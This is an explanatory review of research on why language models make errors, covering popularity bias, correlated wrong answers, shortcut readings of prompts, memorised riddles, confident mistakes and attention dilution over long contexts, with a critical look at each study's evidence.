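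Results for smaller models were mixed. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did not get worse when all the wrong options were popular, perhaps because a famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. But one very popular wrong option alongside two moderately popular ones lowered their scores by five to six points. Abdallah and colleagues also report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest setting. This is weaker evidence that models prefer popular answers, because every wrong answer in that setting was popular by design.

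A word's frequency alone doesn't determine which answer models give most often. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity", which is not a common word, 46% of the time. Of the words the models gave in each category, the one most common in general use was the winning answer in only 14 categories. Drawing answers in proportion to word frequency would have given the winning answer an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Common words did appear more often among the answers, so frequency seems to help a word become a candidate.

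Ruscio and Thompson's *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found something similar inside models of up to 14 billion parameters. They divided each token's final score into a baseline, averaged over many questions, and a part specific to the current question. The baseline was linked to token frequency, so a common wrong name can start with a higher score than a rare right one. But removing the component linked to frequency changed only some of the models' choices and rarely restored the right answer.

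### Do invented claims lean one way politically?

In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used political news to test whether a model's preference is always present or appears only when the model has little other information. They took 21,727 US articles from 2012 to 2022 that experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B wrote a neutral question about each article, and four models answered it using only the article. One program marked sentences in the answers that the article didn't support, and another classified those as left-leaning or right-leaning.

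DeepSeek 7B Chat had the most unsupported sentences (21%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (8%). The classifier labelled 67.5% of the unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and the figure was still 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. The models were also less certain when they wrote unsupported sentences, with an average entropy of 0.64 per token, compared with 0.32 for supported ones.

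If the model leans left only when it is uncertain, the share of its unsupported sentences that lean left should rise with entropy. If it always leans left, that share should stay the same.

| Model | Unsupported sentences labelled left | Odds of "left" for each extra unit of entropy | What the result fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 69.8% | multiplied by 2.32 | lean depends on uncertainty |
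| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | multiplied by 1.47 | lean depends on uncertainty |
| Mistral 7B | 67.0% | multiplied by 0.71, not statistically significant | lean is always present |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | multiplied by 1.58, but anywhere from 0.62 to 4.03 is plausible | uninformative |

GPT-4o-mini's result was uninformative because OpenAI's service provides probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Entropy calculated from these probabilities was almost the same for supported and unsupported sentences.

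Supported and unsupported sentences differ by about a third of a unit of entropy. A rise of 0.3, which is more typical than a full unit, would increase DeepSeek's left-leaning share from about 70% to 75%, and Llama's from 64% to 67%. If entropy fell by 0.3 instead, both shares would still be well above half. Uncertainty therefore seems to strengthen an existing lean in these two models, which is less than the first hypothesis claims.

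The weak point is the classifier, which scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and was trained on whole articles but had to judge single sentences. The researchers compared its output with an even split between left and right. A better comparison would be the share of *supported* sentences that it labels left, because a classifier that tends to label sentences left would produce a left majority whatever the models wrote. A constant tendency would produce the same pattern as Mistral's result. It would not by itself explain why the share labeled left rose with entropy in DeepSeek and Llama, so that finding is more secure.

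### Why different models make the same wrong choice

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both answered wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

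This is evidence against pure chance, but the models could still be guessing. Suppose two models don't know an answer, and each draws separately from the same uneven distribution, with 75% on one wrong option, 15% on another and 10% on the last. They will agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). Models trained on much the same text may well have similar distributions.

Some of the agreement could also come from models preferring the same answer letters. Ding allowed for this by calculating how often two models would agree if each kept its own mix of wrong letters but spread them at random over the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67%, compared with a predicted 31%. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed (38% predicted), and the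 same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (27% predicted), though the Opus comparison has too few questions to rule out chance. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, and on those questions the models may agree because they both chose the correct answer.

Similar training text is probably not the whole explanation. Parikh found that the models' one-word answers were more concentrated than people's survey answers in 18 of 20 categories. The models' second choices also matched, and when a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. Parikh also examined published versions of open models from several stages of training. The largest single shift towards the common answers came at the start of post-training, when developers trained the models on example responses.

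Shared errors make grading less accurate when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

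## Why do models fail on questions whose facts they know?

Guessing can explain why a model that doesn't know a chemist's birth year writes one anyway. It explains less well why a model states a fact correctly when asked directly, then fails a harder question that depends on the same fact. Several research groups attribute such errors to shortcuts, which are frequent associations from training that let a model answer without using the detail in the prompt that determines the correct answer.

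In the best-known example, from February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, but he needed to get the car there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. Only five models answered correctly across the repeated trials, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

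Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the same model can answer a question correctly every time or never, depending on the surrounding text. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials when the only added text was an instruction to reason in a set structure. When that instruction was inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model gave that answer in none of 20 trials.

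### Two scientists and two probe questions

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked separately whether models knew the facts they needed. They picked pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles from a set of 9,090. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography that fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

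Each of the 2,925 questions came with two probe questions, each testing whether a model knows one of the facts needed for the harder question. In this case, the probes were whether Einstein won the physics prize and whether Witten did. The researchers asked each probe in a separate conversation, and the models could not search the web.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Both probes right | Error rate when both right | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors with both right |
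|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
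| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% |

At low thinking, Claude's error rate was about half as high on questions where it had both probes right (18.99%) as on the rest (39.74%). The last column shows that 60.66% of its errors still came on questions where it had both right, but those were 76.34% of all the questions, so they would have accounted for about 76% of the errors if knowing the facts made no difference. The 18.99% error rate is a problem for the guessing account, because it means Claude failed nearly one in five questions whose facts it knew.

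Lucky guesses may explain some of that remainder, since the probes are yes-or-no questions. The probe about the wrong candidate matters more, because it rules that person out. Claude got only that probe wrong on 489 questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it should have guessed right about as often as wrong, so about 489 of the 2,233 questions where it got both probes right would be lucky guesses. If it answered those questions wrong as often as the 489 where it missed the probe, about 42% of the time, luck would explain about 204 of its 424 errors in this group. The other 220 would be spread over 1,744 questions, an error rate of about 13%. This calculation is rough and would change if the model guessed unevenly, but lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole effect.

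Hu and colleagues also ran the questions with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. The models then made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. They could therefore compare two people when given the facts, but sometimes failed to retrieve the deciding fact when nobody had asked for it. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, probably because a model that writes the fact into its chain of thought can use it much like a supplied profile. It barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse.

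In all eight settings, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, so a general preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors. Claude at low thinking erred 17% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut links a person to a particular award, employer or field, as "Nobel Prize in Physics" is linked to Einstein even in a sentence containing "never". They reached this explanation partly by elimination and did not measure how often such pairings occur in training text.

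Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because Gemini wrote the questions. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was also used to detect the errors of an older model, Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.53, barely better than chance and far below its average of 0.79 in the method's original tests.

For a second test, GPT wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong action. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. A model wrongly advised walking. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4%. These questions had no probes to confirm that the models knew the relevant facts, but it is reasonable to assume they did. Some of the official answers are debatable.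 In one question, payroll scans receipts while a toll agency needs the original, and the official answer is to give payroll a copy. The user could just as well let payroll scan the original and take it back.

### A weighted sum of readings

Hu and colleagues describe a model's answer as a weighted sum over possible readings of the prompt. Each reading pairs a cue in the prompt with a task that the cue suggests:

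P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reading | prompt) × P(answer | reading, prompt)

Suppose the car-wash question has two readings. In one, the cue is "50 metres" and the task is to choose how to cover a short distance, which gives "walk" a probability of 0.95. In the other, the cue is "car wash" and the task is to get the car there, which gives "drive" a probability of 0.95. If the readings have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the overall probability of "walk" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. The second reading favours the right answer, "drive", but has too little weight to make it the more likely output.

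Hu and colleagues assume that once a prompt has suggested two possible readings, nothing else in it changes their relative weights, so the weights have the same ratio as the readings' frequencies in the pretraining text. They define the shortcut as the more frequent reading, and assume that it favours its own answer at least as strongly as the correct reading favours the right one. Their main theorem, which follows from these assumptions, is that the shortcut answer is more probable than the right one.

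Much of the conclusion follows directly from this assumption, because if the deciding detail can't shift the weights, the model has to follow the more common reading. Taken literally, the theorem implies that greedy decoding would fail every question that contains a shortcut, yet every model in the study got most of the questions right. The near-perfect scores with profiles in the prompt also show that added text can change the outcome.

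Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes a special case, in which the two cues rarely appeared together in training. They also prove a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide each reading's weight by up to some factor *B*. The shortcut reading is then sure to outweigh the correct one only if it is more than *B*² times as frequent. In the car-wash example it is four times as frequent, so with *B* = 3 the prompt could cut the walking reading from 0.8 to 0.27 and raise the driving reading from 0.2 to 0.6 (before rescaling), and driving would outweigh walking. The looser version is more believable, but it can't be used to predict which questions a model will miss unless someone measures both *B* and the training frequencies. Hu and colleagues measured neither, and say that their evidence concerns behaviour, not mechanism.

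### How far the wording moves the answer

Li and colleagues came close to testing the assumption directly. They computed the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" in seven models with downloadable weights, as the distance in the prompt rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash, where driving is always right, and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer depends on the distance. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and the difference in log-probability would hardly change.

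None of the seven models did this. Each model's car-wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee-shop curve, but was shifted towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount. The shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 units, which multiplies the odds of "drive" by about 7 to 24,000. The wording therefore does change the weights, and the strict assumption fails for these models. But distance still affected the answer to the car-wash question, where it should have had no influence. Six of the seven still preferred walking at 100 metres, and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

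The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" at every distance, but its curve also varied with distance. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. A model can therefore pass the car-wash test without treating the need to bring the car as decisive.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios to see how common this is. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one, changing a couch to a lamp changes which action people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time when the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials where it did not apply, the model acted as if it did. Across the ten models tested, this error rate ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for human raters. Some correct answers to trap questions must therefore come from a habit of choosing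 the cautious option. The models still did worst when the requirement was that an object be present, as in the car-wash question.

### Riddles and mammoths

In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots have given the same answer to altered versions of the riddle where it no longer fits. This may be because the training text contains many copies of the original and very few variants, so the model learns a strong link between the opening and the answer.

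*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 30 riddles and an altered version of each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

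The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the twin. A lack of knowledge would not produce that pattern. The twins still end with "How is this possible?", which encourages readers to look for a trick, and the models answered without extended reasoning, but most people answered correctly despite the same wording.

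Scott Alexander noticed that chatbots often answered "yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. In tests mostly on GPT-4, ChatGPT correctly answered "no" for Neanderthals, steppe bison and Steller's sea cows, which counts against the explanation that the model takes "December" to mean any December in history. It also answered "no" when the question specified *mainland* mammoths. A small population survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until the time of the Egyptian pyramids. The many news stories about this discovery made "mammoths were still alive" a familiar phrase, which may tip the answer to "yes". One person ran these tests, without a fixed procedure, and the newer GPT-5 got nearly all of the same person's trick questions right.

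### Wrong and certain

Most of these results don't show how much probability a model gave its wrong answer. The car-wash test by Li and colleagues is an exception. At 100 metres, each of the six models that preferred walking favoured it by average odds of about 9 to 1 or more. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave exactly that answer in one greedy run and in five samples at temperature 0.5. They then put new text in front of the question and collected the cases where the model now got it wrong.

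One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain by these thresholds.

An answer can count as certain by this standard without having a probability close to 100%. For the base model Mistral-7B, the threshold on the first measure was a probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence of confident errors, because about a fifth of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This fits the finding that post-training makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answer is right.

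Simhi and colleagues then checked whether the confident errors were just noise. They compared the sets of questions that produced confident errors under two different introductory texts. They measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap was above chance for every model and every measure of certainty, so confident errors depend partly on the question.

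The introductory texts are the main weakness. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, the model has to answer as Bob, a student who is less smart than his classmate Alice. Bob only needs half marks to pass, and he is told that guessing is better than leaving a blank. A language model that continues this story well should sometimes write a wrong answer, because Bob would. Role-play could also explain some of the overlap, if both texts suggest a struggling pupil and the same questions seem hard for such a pupil. This explanation is less convincing for the first text, where the model is the child's helper and has no obvious reason to make mistakes.

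A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), runs the same three checks with a more natural prompt and treats confident errors as a separate category when the model knows the answer. The 2025 experiments used 2024 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the 10–40% range is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

### Knowledge, choice or reading

The prompts in these experiments are mostly a few sentences long, so focus that fades over a long text can't be the cause. The process might go wrong in three other places, and an error in each would produce different results.

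If a model lacks a fact, it should fail under every wording of the question, and supplying the fact should fix the error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea, rewording each question up to 30 times and varying the instructions and decoding settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version failed and the model never expressed doubt. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah. As predicted, existing methods for correcting errors worked much better on semantic illusions.

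But one right answer in 30 is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses correctly a tenth of the time has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' data, the typical semantic illusion produced a right answer on only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model, so the model may have been guessing on many of these questions. Simhi and colleagues' experiment required six right answers out of six, which is much stronger evidence of knowledge.

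If the fault is in the choice, the model registers the deciding detail but something else outweighs it. The answer should then change gradually as the misleading cue gets stronger or weaker, as happened when Li and colleagues varied the distance. A model might also mention the problem and carry on regardless. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often. It used 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but complied anyway on 44% of all requests.

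Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models then answered correctly over 90% of the time. The overall failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that had already fooled a strong model.

If the model misreads the task, it answers a different question from the one asked. Its explanation should make sense for that other question, and changing the familiar wording should help, while adding facts should not help much. The altered riddles fit this best, since in 90.8% of their errors on them, the models looked for a trick, as the original riddle would require. The mammoth question also fits, because adding "mainland" was enough to change the answer.

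The scientist pairs fit none of the three neatly. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, as it would if the models lacked the knowledge, yet the models could often state both facts when asked. Most likely, they had stored the deciding fact but did not retrieve it while answering the larger question. If so, making a model state the deciding fact before it answers should prevent most of these errors. Hu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

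The same remedy may do little when the fault is in the choice. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. They scored each model on whether its answer changed when they removed the requirement. Of the 12 combinations, only one gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check first whether a task is feasible, but they tested only impossible requests, so a model that had become more likely to call any request impossible would have scored just as well.

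## Does a model lose track of its task as the text grows?

The claim that models lose track of their task applies to texts longer than the car-wash question, such as the list of scientists. Further down that list, the model may start to include doubtful names that it would have left out near the top.

To support the explanation that a model loses track of its task, researchers have to show that the instruction's influence weakens as the text grows and that this causes errors. Late errors alone aren't enough evidence, because later items may be harder and earlier mistakes can lead to new ones. Agents that drop one goal for another over many actions are a separate case, because the competing goal, rather than the length of the text, may cause the switch.

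### How added text can dilute an instruction

Attention weights add up to one, so added tokens can reduce the attention given to earlier ones. *Look on Demand* (2026) applies this to models that reason about images. The image supplies a fixed number of tokens, while each new reasoning token adds to the softmax denominator, so the image's share of attention shrinks. Researchers call this attention dilution, and it could similarly affect an instruction at the top of a chat.

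Suppose the instruction to leave out doubtful scientists takes up 15 tokens, each with an attention score of *s*, and every other token has a score of 0. With *n* other tokens in the context, the instruction's share of the attention is:

15*e*^s / (15*e*^s + *n*)

| Score of each instruction token | 30 tokens in context | 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
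| 3 | 95% | 51% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 96% | 75% | 23% |

A score of 0 gives every token equal weight. With a score of 6, the instruction still has three quarters of the weight at 2,000 tokens. If the rest of the text grows tenfold, the instruction's score needs to rise by only about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep the same share.

The model also computes new attention scores at every position, so the instruction could score highly when the model is about to choose a name and hardly at all when it is halfway through a birth year, where the instruction is irrelevant. A low average score would then do no harm. The model can repeat the instruction in its chain of thought, which puts a copy close by. Even if it doesn't, it used the instruction when it processed the earlier items, so attending to those items can recover some of the instruction's information. Dilution is possible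 in any model with this kind of attention, but its size and effect depend on what the model learned in training.

### Inside correct and failed reasoning

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, mapped how much each step of a model's reasoning depends on the question and on earlier steps. They multiplied each attention weight by how much a small change in it would affect the probability of the token the model wrote. They then pooled these scores by step and compared correct and failed answers to the same problems in three open models.

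In the early layers, correct answers still depended visibly on the question and drew on several earlier steps, while failed answers depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and very little on the question. In the later layers, the link between the final answer and the reasoning weakened in both groups, but faster in the failed answers.

The loss-of-focus account predicts this pattern, but the failure itself could also cause it. A model correcting an error it made at step 4 needs to attend more to step 4 than to the question. If failed attempts also run longer, the question will get a smaller share of attention whatever caused the failure.

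Xu and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they changed the attention directly. While a model was reasoning, they raised the share of attention on the question whenever it fell below a floor. While the model was writing its answer, they did the same for attention on the reasoning. They also copied a small average of each finished step's internal values into the start of the next step. On AIME 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7% for R1-Distill-32B and from 62.0% to 69.2% for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Over the 2024 and 2025 problems together, R1-Distill-32B gained 6.8 points, compared with 1.2 points when the same extra computation was used for longer reasoning. Of the errors corrected, 38% involved a forgotten premise and another 34% involved a result that was not carried forward.

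These gains suggest that poor links between steps cause some errors. However, the change in attention can't explain the whole gain. On the 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose by 2.5 points with the attention floor alone, 2.0 with the copied values alone, and 7.2 with both. Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved". The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models, whose internal values are not public.

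In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the input in Qwen3, an open model that can reason at length or answer directly. The share of attention on the original input shrank as the model reasoned longer. They consider this inevitable, partly because the total in the softmax grows and partly because the model's position encoding lowers the scores of distant tokens. The softmax argument shows only that the share must fall somewhat if the scores stay the same, and the table shows that the fall can range from trivial to nearly complete. Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning made models less resistant to adversarial prompts, and that repeating the input after the reasoning restored some of that resistance.

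### Failures with more attention to the instruction

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that failed responses attend more to an instruction than successful ones do. If models failed because they lost track of the instruction, failed responses should attend to it less. The researchers took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its correct answer, such as the method, the length or a keyword, into requirements. They then added five of these requirements to the problem and asked the model again. Its earlier answer had already met all five, so adding them should have made no difference.

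Every model did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the coding problems and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B, a smaller open model, solved only 38.2% of the coding problems it had solved before.

Part of this loss occurs even without the added requirements. When Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems to make them equally long without adding requirements, six models solved 93% to 98% of them, compared with 86% to 91% with the requirements. For most of the models, the loss from rewording was about half of the total loss, although the researchers call it negligible. Some loss is to be expected, because the test includes only problems that the model got right the first time, sometimes by luck.

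The models hadn't lost track of the requirements. In a separate test with up to 16 required keywords, they met over 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

For each attention operation, the researchers took the most heavily weighted tokens that together received half the weight, and calculated what fraction of them belonged to the requirements. They divided this fraction by the requirements' share of all the tokens in the context. In seven models working on maths problems, this score was higher in failed responses than in successful ones at most points, and the gap was widest near the end.

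Because the score divides the requirements' share of the top tokens by their share of the context, it can rise even if dilution is occurring. Suppose the requirements take up 50 tokens, which is 25% of a 200-token context and 2.5% of a 2,000-token one. If they make up 25% of the top tokens at the start and 5% at the end, the score doubles from 1 to 2, although their share of the top tokens has fallen by four fifths.

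The gap between failed and successful responses is harder to explain by a fading instruction. It could arise if the requirements took weight away from the problem, so that more weight on "use exactly six sentences" left less for the numbers in a maths problem. The failed answers that Xu and colleagues studied also depended too little on the question. On this reading, both groups of models gave the problem too little weight, but in Xu and colleagues' study the weight went to the model's own recent text rather than to the requirements.

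### What attention weights can show about cause

An attention weight gives a position's share of a blend of information from across the text. It doesn't show what information that position holds or whether removing the position would change the output. Xu and colleagues included the output's sensitivity in their maps because earlier research had found that different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction.

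*GeoReason* (2026) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a model solved maths problems with pictures, and its attention to the picture declined as it reasoned. When the researchers removed the picture midway, accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.1% to 40.9%. The falling attention weights alone don't show whether the model stopped using a picture it still needed or had already written down what it needed, in which case the decline did no harm.

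Unlike a picture, which a model can use once and be finished with, an instruction such as "leave out anyone whose birth year you are unsure of" applies to every item. Low attention to such an instruction is therefore more worrying, but we could show that it mattered only if changing the instruction or the attention also changed the output.

### The "deterministic horizon"

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that attention limits how many exact steps a model can take. Their main test is a puzzle in which the model must put a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. The horizon, the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%, lay between 19 and 31 for the twelve models they tested.

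If a model made errors at a constant rate, accuracy would still fall with every added step. Guo and colleagues propose that the rate itself rises because attention to the current state gets weaker. For GPT-4o, they set the chance of an error at step *d* to 0.02 + 0.001*d*, or 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is then at most:

exp(−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*(*m* + 1))

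This gives success rates of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. These closely match GPT-4o's results because the researchers chose the numbers in the calculation to fit them. With a constant error rate of 2%, the success rate would fall to 50% only after about 35 steps.

The formula describes the results well, but the evidence that attention is responsible is weak. The researchers calculate that the effect they attribute to attention has to grow by about 5% per step. They measured how widely attention spreads over the text and found that its entropy grew by 0.023 bits per step from a typical value of 4.2 bits, or about 0.55%. That is roughly 11% of the required growth. The other 89% would have to come from falling attention to the tokens that hold the current state, which they did not measure.

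Guo and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of −0.68 to −0.74 in five open models. They acknowledge that the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other, because both change with the number of steps. Some of the increase in spread is also automatic, because a longer text has more tokens to attend to.

Puzzles that need more swaps are also harder because the model has to find a longer sequence of swaps, as well as keep track of the items. When the researchers gave models access to a program that searches for the solution, accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. But the program does both the searching and the tracking, so we can't tell from this result which of them was difficult for the models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length added only 0.9 points.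 Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a fixed limit, though a result from one small model is weak evidence for that.

The horizon isn't a general limit on the number of steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of simple deductions such as "if A then B", with random symbols and no irrelevant text. At 128 steps, all five instruction-tuned models answered every question correctly, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 95% and DeepSeek-R1-14B 85%. The chains were in the prompt, and the instruction-tuned models only had to give a short answer, so the test is better evidence about following a long argument than about writing one. It is also less demanding than the puzzle, because each deduction passes on a single fact, while each swap changes the order of up to 16 items.

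In the puzzle study, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 27 steps. The older and smaller o3-mini had the longest horizon, at 31 steps, so a newer model does not necessarily have a longer one. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort, and a higher setting might have extended their horizons.

### Length with nothing to read

A long context usually contains material that could distract a model, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the material hurts performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They split short problems into the facts and the question and put filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question exactly.

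With about 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. In one example, a model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. It solved the short version correctly. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

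In one version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. Masked tokens get no weight in the softmax, so they don't reduce the weight on the facts, and dilution doesn't explain this loss. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. The models may handle large distances badly because their position encoding works less well over them, or because they saw few such distances in training.

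The effect was smaller in most of the commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 1.0 on multiple-choice questions and none on adding up variables. Gemini improved by 6.2 points on the maths. Claude 3.5 appears to have lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but two of its four tasks have identical figures in every column, which looks like a copying error, so its results may be unreliable. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment is poor evidence about current ones.

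It is also only indirect evidence that models lose track of the task. The question and the format instructions came at the very end, close to where the answer began, so the models had trouble using distant facts rather than following a distant instruction. The researchers also supplied the filler themselves. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to the case of the scientists list, because there the extra text is the model's own. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters all did worse on later problems when their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The paper attributes this to attention dilution and suggests that future models should summarise their progress and discard the old working. But earlier reasoning also contains numbers and conclusions that a model could confuse with those of the current problem, so length may not be the cause.

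Du and colleagues tested a similar remedy. They had GPT-4o copy out the relevant facts, then put those facts directly before the question in a new, short prompt. This raised its score on a long-context test by up to 4%.

### Irrelevant details and longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, they told models that the user had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. With little or no reasoning, nearly every model answered two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

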